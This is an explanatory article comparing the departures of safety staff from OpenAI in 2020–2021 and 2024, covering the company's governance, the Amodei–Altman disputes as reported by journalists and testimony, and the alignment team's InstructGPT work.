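# Safety staff exits from OpenAI in 2020–2021 and in 2024 compared

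## What means did OpenAI's safety staff have to influence the company?

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and several others founded it in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Altman had written earlier that year, as Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of OpenAI* records, that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Some of the people OpenAI hired had the job of reducing such dangers. They included alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems do what people intend, and policy staff, who study how companies and governments should handle the technology. Twice, a number of these safety staff left within a short time:

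- On 29 December 2020, OpenAI (2020) announced that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving with "a handful" of colleagues to start a new project.
- In early 2021 most of the leavers founded Anthropic, now a direct competitor. Keach Hagey and Berber Jin of the *Wall Street Journal*, in a 2026 account that To Vima carried, count Amodei, his sister Daniela and nearly a dozen others.
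- In July 2023 OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, whose task was to align AI smarter than humans.
- By mid-May 2024 the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo had resigned in protest, after losing confidence in the company, as Fortune (2024) reported.
- In May 2024 Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, one of the lead safety researchers, left too, and OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team. Sutskever started a company called Safe Superintelligence, according to Fortune (2024), and Leike went to Anthropic. Other safety and policy staff resigned or lost their jobs at other points in the year.

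Many in both groups had worked at OpenAI because they thought a person worried about AI could do more good inside a company building it than outside. How much they could influence the company depended a good deal on who could overrule whom.

### Who could overrule whom, 2015–2020

OpenAI initially had a simple structure. OpenAI, Inc. was a charity with no shareholders, and its board of directors had final authority. The directors could hire and fire the chief executive, and they owed their duty to the mission. In its tax filings for 2016 and 2017, which Fortune (2026) reviewed, OpenAI described its goal as benefiting humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". While planning the organisation in November 2015, Altman had proposed requiring the board's approval before releasing any technology that could endanger humanity.

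Safety staff could complain to OpenAI's directors but had no vote on who the directors were, and nobody inside the company could overrule the board. Outside it, the attorneys general of Delaware and California could in principle step in because they supervise charities there, so Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* later appealed to them, quoting the clause in OpenAI's articles of incorporation against "the private gain of any person". Donors had much less power. Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its first years, left the board in February 2018 and eventually sued over its turn to profit. A jury found in May 2026 that he had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

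In 2018 OpenAI published its Charter, a short statement of principles. OpenAI defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) in it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and declared that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". It also promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any value-aligned and safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

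The Charter did not change anyone's authority within OpenAI, but it gave staff some leverage because they could cite it when they disagreed with their managers. OpenAI left the specifics of its commitment to assist rivals to "case-by-case agreements". In practice, executives and the board would decide which rivals counted as value-aligned and how close to building AGI they had to be.

The Charter gained more legal weight in March 2019, when OpenAI set up OpenAI LP, a "capped-profit" company in which investors and employees could hold stakes. OpenAI had concluded that it needed billions of dollars, much of it for compute (the computing power used to train, study and run AI models). The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. The cap was generous, since in TechCrunch's example, a $10 million investment would reach it only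 after generating $1 billion.

As safeguards, OpenAI gave the nonprofit's board control of the new company and had every investor and employee sign an agreement that the Charter came first, even if they lost some or all of their financial stakes (OpenAI, 2019). Only a minority of directors could hold stakes at one time, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

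On paper, the board's five outsiders (Adam D'Angelo, Holden Karnofsky, Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Tasha McCauley) could outvote its three executives (Altman, Brockman and Sutskever) if they agreed. No employee from the safety or policy teams had a seat. The change also meant that the company's roughly 100 employees, including safety staff, could for the first time profit personally if it grew.

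Four months later Microsoft invested $1 billion in what Microsoft (2019) described as a partnership founded on shared values. Outside investors got no voting rights over management decisions (Fortune, 2025), so Microsoft could not formally overrule anybody. Its influence came from supplying compute. OpenAI made Microsoft its exclusive cloud provider and its preferred partner for commercialising "pre-AGI technologies" (OpenAI, 2019). In March OpenAI had still said it would focus exclusively on new technology, not commercial products. By July it planned to license some of that technology, and in 2020 it launched its first commercial product, a service that let other firms' software use its language model GPT-3.

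After that, a board that wanted to slow down would have had to contend with a supplier, paying customers and employees who held stakes, though none of them had a vote. The directors kept their formal power and used it in November 2023 to remove Altman as chief executive, but he returned within days. The nonprofit has been called the OpenAI Foundation since a restructuring in October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

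### Why people worried about AI took jobs and board seats there

OpenAI argued in its Charter that policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough, and that an organisation that wanted to affect how AGI turned out had to be at the front of the field. This offered people who thought AI might end in catastrophe a reason to join a company trying to build it, despite their obvious reason to stay away. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, reached a similar view and wrote down its reasoning.

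In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI, paid as $10 million a year for three years. The grant gave Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, a seat on OpenAI's board, where he would oversee safety and governance work jointly with one other director. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, especially the chance to help shape OpenAI's approach to safety.

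The argument was roughly that a very small number of industrial laboratories were aiming at transformative AI, had top researchers and were advancing the state of the art. OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, fitted this description best. If transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than any organisation devoted purely to reducing risk. Nobody can plan well a decade ahead, so a close working relationship looked better than a bet on one line of research because it would help in many possible situations. Safety research would also gain standing in the field if a leading laboratory took it seriously.

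Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and to encourage alignment research and analysis of future policy problems, along with good basic research. He and his colleagues had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI broadly, because they thought some breakthroughs might have to stay secret. By 2017 they knew of no clear disagreement, but they thought new ones were likely.

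Open Philanthropy disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei. He also shared a house with her brother Dario and Paul Christiano, both of whom were OpenAI researchers and technical advisers to Open Philanthropy. By the time Daniela joined OpenAI, she and Karnofsky had married. A director with special responsibility for safety was thus the husband of one manager and the brother-in-law of another. This probably gave the Amodeis and their allies a sympathetic board member, but executives who disagreed with them could reasonably question his neutrality.

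The blogger Benjamin Ross Hoffman (not the OpenAI director Reid Hoffman) questioned this bargain in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017). He argued that $30 million was not a meaningful sum to OpenAI, so OpenAI must be getting something else. He suggested that this was endorsement, because a respected funder of safety work was vouching for the project. By his count, the grant exceeded all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined.

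A defence of the grant starts from much the same premise. In the forum thread *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, one contributor recalls that Altman was not selling a seat to close a deal and would have been relaxed about a refusal. A comment there rejects the idea that the grant brought OpenAI into existence, which would mean that it did little harm. That may well be right. But if OpenAI could do without the grant, Open Philanthropy could not get much by threatening to withdraw it, and Karnofsky's influence had to rest on his one vote and his powers of persuasion. The same comment describes him as "holding space for safety and governance concerns", and concedes that any single director's effect is hard to establish.

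### Exit and voice

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, is the standard account of this kind of predicament. When an organisation gets worse, the people who depend on it can leave, which he called exit, or stay and object, which he called voice. Exit needs no argument, but managers learn little from it about what they did wrong. They learn more from voice, but it takes effort and may achieve nothing, so people use it when they care about the outcome and think they have a fair chance of changing it.

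Managers listen when ignoring a complaint would have consequences for them. Hirschman thought that people who can easily leave are less inclined to object, but that their objections have more force because managers know they may leave. The threat of exit does nothing if everybody knows the objector will stay, or if their departure would not hurt the organisation.

Carrying out the threat to leave can weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality tend to notice a decline first and leave first, and they would also have complained most effectively. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian state railway, which kept running badly even after lorries began to compete with it. Its most demanding customers had switched to the lorries, public money made up for the lost fares, and the remaining passengers and shippers put up with the service.

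Two more of Hirschman's points fit an AI company closely. The first is that people who leave an organization can still be affected by the harm it does. Unlike a driver who gives up a bad make of car, a researcher who quits a careless AI laboratory still lives in the same world as its products. This gives worried people a reason to stay long after they have stopped expecting much. The second is that dissenters who stay become predictable, and their colleagues learn to discount their objections, as Hirschman observed of American officials who doubted the Vietnam War but did not resign.

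More than fifty years after *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, *Taking Voice Seriously* amended the theory, arguing that leaders respond to discontent when members can leave easily or cannot leave at all, but respond less in between. OpenAI's employees after 2019 seem to fit the in-between case. Other laboratories would hire them, but leaving could mean giving up part of a stake in a fast-growing company.

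### The means open to staff

Safety staff at OpenAI could try five things, and people at different ranks had them in very different amounts.

All safety staff could try to persuade their colleagues and the leadership. In a company of about 100 people, a researcher could easily write a memo to the leadership or raise a point at a meeting, and could quote the Charter in support. But nobody was obliged to act on what they said.

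Formal authority, the right to make a decision without first persuading others, was much rarer. Dario Amodei had a good deal of it, since he set the direction of research together with Sutskever, as OpenAI acknowledged when he left. But he reported to Altman, and only the board could overrule Altman.

Staff who lacked rank could still have influence if they controlled something scarce. Amodei and his team had built GPT-2 and GPT-3, and very few people had that experience in 2020. (Because he also built models, "safety staff" only partly describes him.) Someone who only studied risks had less of this leverage, because the company could finish and sell a model without them. Compute was also scarce, and from 2019 the company depended on Microsoft for it. Management decided how to divide it, so a safety team kept its share only as long as the executives agreed.

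Access to the board mattered because only the directors had authority over the chief executive. The 2020–2021 group had Karnofsky on the board. Among the 2024 group, Sutskever had been a director until the crisis of November 2023. Executives recognized that this access mattered. According to To Vima, Altman once accused the Amodeis of encouraging colleagues to send the board negative feedback about him, which they denied.

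The threat to leave could strengthen all of these. It is strongest when several people with rare skills can leave together and get funding elsewhere, and it has little effect if managers would be glad to see them go. Dario Amodei was in the strong position in late 2020. Altman went to his house to ask him to stay. Amodei replied that he would accept nothing less than reporting directly to the board, and he left weeks later.

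## Who left in 2020–2021, and why?

Dario Amodei told OpenAI's employees at a video meeting in December 2020 that he was leaving, and six colleagues resigned with him. In the last minutes of the meeting, Jack Clark, the head of policy, typed into the chat that he loved them all. OpenAI then removed the seven leavers from the meeting, cancelled their email and Slack accounts, and locked their laptops remotely.

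These details come from the journalist Kevin Roose, who interviewed more than 150 people for a book and told part of the story in *The Atlantic* in September 2026. *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事* (龙) and *好多瓜！Altman与Dario闹掰内幕给我看爽了* (量子位, 2026) summarise the reporting in Chinese. The seven had prepared for the break in a private Slack group, where they discussed which researchers to take, where to find money, how many graphics processors they would need and what to call the new company.

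Daniela Amodei also gave the number as seven in an interview for the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), describing "a team of seven people who moved over together from OpenAI". OpenAI mentioned only "a handful" of colleagues, and the *Wall Street Journal* reporters Hagey and Jin count nearly a dozen besides the Amodeis. The figures are compatible if the highest includes people who followed over the next two months.

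### The leavers

| Person | Kind of work | Post or main work at OpenAI | Left | Went to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Models and safety | Vice president of research | December 2020 | Anthropic, as chief executive |
| Tom Brown | Models | Engineer, first author of the GPT-3 paper | Around the turn of the year | Anthropic |
| Sam McCandlish | Models | Researcher on scaling laws | Around the turn of the year | Anthropic |
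| Ben Mann | Models | Engineer on GPT-3 | Around the turn of the year | Anthropic |
| Tom Henighan | Models | Researcher on scaling laws | Around the turn of the year | Anthropic |
| Jared Kaplan | Models | Outside physicist working on scaling laws | Early 2021 | Anthropic |
| Nicholas Joseph | Models | Researcher | About January 2021 | Anthropic |
| Daniela Amodei | Safety and policy | Vice president of safety and policy | December 2020 | Anthropic, as president |
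| Jack Clark | Policy | Head of policy | December 2020 | Anthropic |
| Chris Olah | Safety | Researcher on interpretability, the study of what happens inside models | December 2020 | Anthropic |
| Amanda Askell | Policy | Researcher on AI ethics and policy | About February 2021 | Anthropic |
| Paul Christiano | Safety | Head of the alignment team | End of January 2021 | Alignment Research Center |

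The dates for Joseph and Askell come from their LinkedIn profiles. Jacob Jackson, an engineer, left around the same time to work on his own project.

Kaplan is an unusual case because he was a Johns Hopkins University professor who did research with OpenAI, not an ordinary employee. He was the first author of OpenAI's 2020 paper on scaling laws, which listed him under both institutions, and an author of the GPT-3 paper.

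Scaling laws were a large part of what the model builders in this group had in common. Dario Amodei told the Future of Life Institute that each doubling of a language model's size lowers its error in predicting the next word by about the same amount. Some abilities nevertheless appear suddenly. A model with five billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) always failed to add three-digit numbers, while one with a hundred billion got 70 or 80% of the sums right. In 2017 Amodei wrote a 26-page internal paper, "Big Blob of Compute", arguing that machine intelligence is mostly a matter of size. 龙 credits the paper with pushing OpenAI towards large language models.

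About half of the people in the table mainly built models, so calling the whole group safety staff would be misleading. But safety work and model building overlapped. In a July 2025 interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), Amodei recalled that GPT-2 and GPT-3 had grown out of alignment research. He said that he, Christiano and some of Anthropic's later founders had invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. It did not work on GPT-1, which was too small, so they built larger models to study it.

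This recollection is convenient for Amodei, given how much GPT-3 sped up the race to build such systems. But it fits what the group had published. Some of its members had written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an early and influential list of research problems, and had worked on learning from human preferences before GPT-2 existed. Most of them probably did believe that building bigger models was a way of doing safety research, though anyone who thought that building them was itself the danger would have seen the group as part of the problem.

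### Paul Christiano's separate departure

Christiano left within weeks of the others but did not join Anthropic. He founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit for theoretical work on alignment, and was initially its only researcher. When he took questions from the public on 30 April and 1 May 2021, someone asked why so many people had left OpenAI at once. His reply, in *AMA*, is one of the few first-hand explanations from that year.

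Christiano left largely because he wanted to do more conceptual and theoretical research, and he thought OpenAI was not the best place for it. He had expected to return to that research eventually, and would probably have left sooner if he had not had to manage the alignment team after another researcher, Geoffrey Irving, left. He was reluctant to speak for the others who left, but conceded that the timing was "definitely not a complete coincidence". Many of the people he talked to at OpenAI had gone, which made staying less valuable to him, and their departures had caused "a lot of safety-relevant shakeups". He also felt it was a good time to change who ran his team, though he admitted this might be a rationalisation.

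After leaving, Christiano still thought OpenAI was a good place for anyone who wanted to do alignment work on real models, and he remained "pretty enthusiastic" about that work. He had spent years at the company trying to get it started, because he thought AI developers might fail at alignment simply by doing a poor job under pressure, and that teams with practice on real models would do better. His team still existed under Jan Leike, who had recently joined OpenAI, and there were other efforts like it.

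That is awkward for anyone who thinks that OpenAI had given up on safety by the end of 2020. Christiano knew the alignment work there better than almost anybody, had no stake in a rival company and was answering within three months of leaving. Of course, he was judging the research and not the executives, and he noted that he was no longer as well informed as he had been. (He joined the boards of OpenAI and its nonprofit in September 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026).)

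### How the leaders fell out, 2016–2019

Hagey and Jin give the fullest account of the quarrel among the executives, in an article carried by To Vima. They interviewed current and former employees of both companies and people close to the leaders, so much of what follows relies on memories, some of them ten years old, from people who took sides.

In early 2016 Brockman, who knew Daniela from the payments company Stripe, often visited the San Francisco house that she and Dario shared with Karnofsky. One day Brockman argued that if AI was going to change everybody's life, its makers had to tell all 300 million Americans what was coming. Dario and Karnofsky doubted it was wise to broadcast the boldest predictions, and Dario thought the government should hear about sensitive subjects first. Brockman concluded that the two of them did not want the public to know. Years later he saw the conversation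 as an early sign of what divided OpenAI from Anthropic.

They still worked together. Dario joined OpenAI in mid-2016 and stayed up late with Brockman training AI agents to play video games. The first serious damage came in 2017, when Musk, then the main funder, asked Brockman and Sutskever for a spreadsheet of every employee and what each had contributed. Between 10% and 20% of the staff of about 60 lost their jobs, including a future co-founder of Anthropic. Dario thought the cuts were handled in a needlessly cruel way.

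That autumn he hired an ethics and policy adviser, who suggested to the leadership that OpenAI could help AI companies coordinate with each other and eventually with the US government. This would be a step towards an international arrangement for advanced AI. Brockman saw a way to raise money from this by selling AGI to governments. When Dario asked which governments, Brockman named the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council, which include Russia and China, so as not to upset the balance between those powers. Dario thought this was close to treason and considered resigning.

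Roose's account is harsher. Five people told him that Brockman and Sutskever had considered an auction in which several great powers would bid for rights to OpenAI's future technology. Their reported reasoning was that AGI mattered so much to national security that governments would eventually take it from private companies, so OpenAI might as well sell it and use the money. In December 2017, Dario emailed Brockman, Sutskever and other executives to object that the plan would worsen an arms race, could lead to human rights abuses and would make OpenAI lose its moral legitimacy. An OpenAI spokesperson told *The Atlantic* that the company had briefly considered becoming an international project but had never considered selling AGI to any country.

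Both accounts could be partly right, if executives talked about a sale that the company never adopted as a plan. Hagey and Jin write that people discussed the idea only briefly, but Dario took it seriously enough to argue against it in an email, which is the earliest known document in the dispute. His objection was clearly about safety, since it concerned who would control AGI and what they would do with it.

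Musk left in early 2018 and Altman took over much of the leadership. Altman and Dario agreed that the layoffs had destroyed the employees' faith in Brockman and Sutskever. Dario said he would stay if Altman promised that those two would not be in charge, and Altman promised. Then, at a meeting about who reported to whom, Brockman revealed that Altman had also promised him and Sutskever that they could dismiss Altman if he performed badly.

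Dario understandably felt that the two promises conflicted, because people who can dismiss the chief executive are in some sense above him. More charitably, Altman may have thought he was conceding very little, since Brockman and Sutskever were both directors by 2019 and directors can vote to remove a chief executive anyway. Even so, he had given each side a reassurance that he would have had trouble repeating in front of the other.

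The next fight was over language models. After the researcher Alec Radford laid the groundwork for the GPT series, Brockman wanted to join the project. Dario, by then research director, wanted to keep him off it. Brockman appealed to Altman, who pressed Dario to give way. Daniela, who led the project with Radford, told Brockman no. Altman pressed her for a compromise, but she said she would sooner give up her role than accept Brockman. Altman asked her to stay.

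At a staff meeting, Dario then listed his reasons for excluding Brockman, including that Radford did not want to work with him. Radford was mortified, because he felt that the executives were using his preferences in their own fight. Brockman and Altman reluctantly gave in. The Amodeis won because they had something the company needed, but winning this way seems to have done damage.

Dario also felt he got too little credit. He told people that Altman played down his contributions, and he was annoyed when Brockman discussed the Charter on a podcast, because he thought he had done more of the work on it than Brockman had. In 2018 Brockman asked him to check a fact on a slide. Dario learned that the slides were for a meeting Brockman and Altman were going to have with Barack Obama, and he was angry that nobody had told him about it.

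### From the Microsoft deal to the peer reviews

While OpenAI was negotiating Microsoft's investment in 2019, Dario argued for protecting the Charter's promise to stop competing with a safer project and help it instead. He thought the most likely way to keep that promise was for the other project to acquire OpenAI, so he insisted that Microsoft should have no power to block an acquisition. According to 龙, Altman replied that Microsoft would not agree to this, and Dario distrusted that explanation.

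This dispute involved the Charter commitment that would have required the greatest sacrifice from OpenAI. If Microsoft could veto an acquisition, a supplier with a commercial interest could stop OpenAI from helping a rival, even if the directors wanted to help. Dario's demand concerned a fairly technical contract term, but it was probably the most concrete attempt in this story to make a written principle enforceable.

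Later in 2019 Dario asked for a promotion to vice president of research. Altman agreed, and in November he told the board by email that Dario would report directly to him and get the same publicity as Brockman and Sutskever. In return Dario had promised not to "denigrate" projects that other people wanted to pursue but he thought little of. This is an unusual condition for a promotion, so Altman must have thought that Dario's criticism of other people's projects had become a problem. Dario must also have cared a lot about publicity.

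The truce lasted a few months, until a meeting in a conference room where Altman accused the Amodeis of stirring up complaints about him to the board. They denied it. Altman said he had heard it from another senior executive, so Daniela brought in the executive, who said she had no idea what he was talking about. Altman then denied having said it, and the Amodeis began to shout at him.

If Hagey and Jin's sources remember this correctly, Altman contradicted himself within minutes and in front of witnesses. Their account does not make clear whether anyone had been sending complaints to the board. Altman had some reason to worry, since Daniela's husband was on the board.

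By March 2020 relations were so bad that Altman asked the executives to write reviews of one another. Brockman wrote a long one accusing Daniela of abusing her power by creating bureaucratic procedures to get her way. He had shown it to Altman, who called it "tough but fair". Daniela answered it point by point, and the argument became so heated that Brockman offered to withdraw the review.

One can read this exchange in two ways. When safety and policy staff slow down a release, they usually do it through procedures, which a product-minded colleague will often see as obstruction. But managers sometimes use procedures to protect their territory, and Daniela had already kept Brockman out of the language project.

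Another dispute in 2020 concerned GPT-3. OpenAI was letting selected customers try the model before its general release, and Dario asked Altman for the list of customers he had approved. Altman sent one, but Dario later claimed to have found a longer list that Altman had not mentioned, according to 龙. By then Dario was keeping a record of times he thought Altman had misled him.

### Amodei's terms and his memo

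In late 2020 a group formed around Dario to start a company, and Daniela led the negotiations over their exit. Dario insisted on reporting directly to the board if he was to stay, and told Altman that he could not work with Brockman.

A year earlier Dario had accepted reporting to Altman as part of his promotion. Now he wanted to report directly to the board. In practice OpenAI would have had two heads, one for research and one for everything else, and the board, which included Dario's brother-in-law, Karnofsky, would have had to settle their disagreements. Few chief executives would agree to this, and Dario may well have known it. The condition suggests that he no longer thought a promise from Altman could solve the problem, since he asked for a position in which he would not need one.

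On 1 October 2025, Sutskever testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI about a 52-page memo he had sent to OpenAI's independent directors in 2023. In it he had listed cases of Altman setting executives against each other. In one, headed "Dario versus Greg, Ilya", he complained that Altman had taken no firm position when Amodei wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired.

Sutskever testified that he blamed Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting these conditions. He did not know exactly what they were, but his overall sense was that they were unfair and that Altman should have refused them outright. He was not a neutral witness, because he and Amodei had led OpenAI's research together, and he would have lost his share of the leadership if Amodei had run all of it.

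Still, his version is similar to Hagey and Jin's. In both, Amodei wants more authority and wants to be rid of Brockman. They differ on whether Amodei demanded that Brockman be fired or only refused to work with him, though the two may have had the same effect in a company of that size.

In his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei wrote a long memo on two types of AI company. Market companies expected to improve the world by building and selling useful products, up to and including AGI, and he counted OpenAI among them. A public-good company would do safety research and deal with the dangers and opportunities that AGI would bring. He wrote that the ideal was 75% public good and 25% market.

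The percentages could refer to staff, money, compute or attention, but the direction is clear enough, and he clearly wanted some commerce. OpenAI's farewell announcement in December fits the memo, since the departing staff had told the company that their project would probably involve less product development and more research.

### Which evidence dates from the time?

Historians would like more documents and fewer memories. The ones known from before or during the split are these:

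- Amodei's email of December 2017 against selling AGI to governments
- Altman's email to the board of November 2019 about the promotion
- the reviews that Brockman and Daniela Amodei exchanged in the spring of 2020
- Amodei's memo of late 2020
- OpenAI's announcement of 29 December 2020

Roose describes the first, and Hagey and Jin describe the next three. Christiano's answers from spring 2021 are nearly as early. Everything else is recollection, including the 2018 promises, the confrontation in the conference room, and Amodei's terms. Amodei's record of Altman's alleged deceptions would be evidence from the time, although he would have been a party to the dispute when he wrote it.

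### Safety and commercial direction

The simplest explanation is that the group left because OpenAI was becoming too commercial. Matuschak's *Anthropic AI* quotes an early press report that attributed the split to differences over direction after Microsoft's investment, citing two people familiar with it. Roose similarly reports that Amodei disliked the decision to commercialise OpenAI's work and thought it betrayed the organisation's founding aim of working without pressure to make a financial return.

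In a November 2024 interview with Lex Fridman (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*, Lex Fridman Podcast), Amodei said it was false that the group had left over the Microsoft deal or because they disliked commercialisation. He said he had built GPT-3 and taken part in selling access to it, and that there had been many discussions about exactly how to do the Microsoft deal. He said he had wanted a cautious and honest way of developing powerful AI, in which safety was more than something a company mentions to attract recruits.

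The memo is useful evidence because Amodei wrote it before he had a company to defend. His denial holds up in the narrow sense that he was not against commerce, since the organisation he proposed was 25% market. But he also wanted public-good work to come first there, and he classed OpenAI as a market company. That is a disagreement about commercial direction in the ordinary sense of the words, and the dispute over Microsoft's veto was part of it. He seems to be denying a cruder claim than the one his critics and sympathisers need to make.

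Dario Amodei's earliest public explanation was milder still, and mentioned no grievance. In 2022 he and Daniela told the Future of Life Institute that the founders had wanted to make a "focused research bet" on scaling and safety together. They had been making that bet inside a larger organisation, and came to think it would be better to have an organisation that made every strategic decision with it in mind. In a July 2023 Fortune interview, *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI*, Amodei added that his group had believed more strongly than most of their colleagues that more compute would keep making models better, almost without end, and that scale alone would not give a model good values.

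The known quarrels had little to do with dangerous models, which weakens the safety explanation. Hagey and Jin describe fights about people, titles and projects, but no case in which Amodei tried to stop OpenAI from releasing something and lost. The exceptions are the proposed sale to governments, Microsoft's veto and perhaps the list of GPT-3 customers, which were all disputes about who would control the technology. This may reflect the period. GPT-3 could write passable paragraphs, and the worry was what its successors would do. People who expected those successors had reason to argue in advance about who would make the decisions.

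### Distrust of Altman

Amodei now gives distrust as his main reason for leaving. In June 2026, he told Bloomberg's Emily Chang in *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* that he had real disagreements with OpenAI about safety, but "that alone is not sufficient to leave". People at Anthropic disagree with him too. He said he could not stay at OpenAI because he felt that he could not trust people, that their values were not what they claimed, and that they were dishonest.

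Amodei came to this explanation gradually. In 2022 he mentioned only the research bet. In 2023 he said the founders "really trusted each other", which could imply that they distrusted others. In 2024 he acknowledged to Fridman that one might think other people were dishonest, and added "Who knows?" In July 2025 he told Kantrowitz, in an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, that companies he had worked for recruited people with a story about their good purpose, which he had come to see as insincere. He said that any safety effort would fail under a leader without sincere motives, and that people working for such a leader were "just contributing to something bad". Lichtenberg (2025), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*, noted that he did not mention Altman directly.

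The change may have come about because Amodei believed all of this in 2020 and became freer to say it as Anthropic grew strong, or because the rivalry coloured his memory. He has a commercial motive. To Vima reports that Anthropic's people privately say their brand strategy is to present the company as the "healthy alternative" to its rivals, and both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. In early 2026, after OpenAI took a Pentagon contract during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, Amodei called OpenAI "mendacious" in a message to his staff.

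The older evidence favours the first reason, at least in part. The conflicting promises of 2018 and the scene in the conference room both concern whether Altman's word could be trusted, and Hagey and Jin report them alongside much that is unflattering to Amodei. Sutskever reached a similar opinion of Altman, although he thought Amodei's demands unfair and had been on the other side of the quarrel. He wrote in 2023 that Altman showed "a consistent pattern of lying". His support is limited because much of his material came from one colleague, Mira Murati, and he testified that he had not checked a number of her claims with the people concerned.

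Altman denies being dishonest. At the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo asked him whether he was completely trustworthy. According to Parameter, he replied "I believe so" and then changed his answer to a plain yes. Molo then confronted him with accusations by former associates, including Amodei. *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (Bloomberg Government) reported that when Molo said people he had done business with had called him a liar, Altman answered "I have heard people say that". *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) gives the core of his defence in its headline. The verdict was based on Musk's delay in suing, so it does not settle who told the truth in 2018 or 2020.

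### Power and credit

Hagey and Jin accept that Anthropic's founders left over concerns about safety, but lean towards an explanation that also includes lasting resentment and ordinary corporate rivalry over power and credit. Sutskever's testimony supports them on power. Their evidence on credit is the podcast, the meeting with Obama and the promise of equal publicity, which Altman put in writing at the time.

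Kantrowitz asked Amodei why he had left, given that he ran the GPT-3 project and used half of OpenAI's compute. Kantrowitz suggested that someone building the leading models was in the best position to make them safe. Amodei agreed that he had that much compute while his team was scaling up GPT-3, but said that training a model doesn't give anyone control over when the company releases it, how the company governs itself and handles its staff, or what it tells the public.

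This is a good argument, and it makes the distinction between safety and power less useful than it first appears. Someone who thinks that such decisions determine whether AI goes well, and that the person making them cannot be trusted, has to want either more authority or a different employer. Amodei asked for more authority and then left. A man who merely wanted to be in charge would have done the same, so neither his demand to report to the board nor his becoming chief executive of Anthropic shows which motive he had.

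The disputes over credit are harder to connect with safety, which gives no obvious reason why Amodei needed to hear about the Obama meeting or why Brockman should not have talked about the Charter on a podcast. The argument that public standing brings influence, and that Amodei wanted influence for good purposes, could excuse almost any vanity. He was probably hurt, and his dislike of Brockman probably made every other disagreement harder to settle.

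The most likely explanation combines these. Amodei wanted a company that gave less weight to products, had stopped believing that Altman would keep agreements about it, and asked for a position that did not depend on Altman's word. Resentment over credit made him less patient but would not by itself explain his 2017 objection to selling AGI, which came before most of the slights.

All this evidence is about a few executives, mostly the Amodeis. Far less is known about why Brown, Olah, Askell and the others left. Some may have shared Dario's opinion of Altman, while others may have had little contact with him. Most had already worked together at OpenAI or Google, and their friends were leaving. Christiano was the only one of them to explain publicly, that spring, how this felt from inside. He had less reason to stay once the people he used to talk to had left, even though he still thought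 well of the work.

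## What happened to safety work at OpenAI between the two exits?

When OpenAI announced Dario Amodei's departure in December 2020, it also announced a reorganisation. Mira Murati, who had helped lead the launch of the company's first commercial product, became senior vice president of research, product and partnerships. Altman called making AI safer "a company-wide priority, and a key part of Mira's new role".

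Until then, safety and policy had been Daniela Amodei's whole job. Now safety was one duty of an executive who also had to build products and look after partners such as Microsoft. There was a reasonable case for combining these duties. Murati argued that using the models in products would give OpenAI experience with deploying them safely, and managers can easily ignore a safety team that has nothing to do with products. She also promised that research on the effects of AI would continue "independent of our immediate product goals". But if a safety concern conflicted with a launch date, the same person would have to weigh the concern, which would bring in no money, against the launch, which would.

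### The alignment team and InstructGPT

Jan Leike joined from DeepMind in early 2021 and became head of alignment. He had co-written the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences with Christiano, Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, so OpenAI had replaced the people who left with someone who shared their approach, and the team's approach changed much less than its membership.

Its best-known work from this period is InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to do what the user asks. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 only to continue text as a web page might. As Leike explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), if someone asked GPT-3 to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, it might go on to gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it was predicting what kind of page the request was on. InstructGPT answered that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back to Earth.

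Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe three steps:

1. The team hired 40 contractors, who wrote examples of good answers, and trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. The contractors ranked several answers to the same request. The team trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer they would prefer.
3. The team trained GPT-3 further, by reinforcement learning, to give answers that the reward model scored highly.

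People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They preferred InstructGPT about 85% of the time when both models had 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the user's text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also produced about a quarter less toxic text than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but it was no less biased. Training InstructGPT took less than 2% of the compute and data used to train GPT-3, according to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022).

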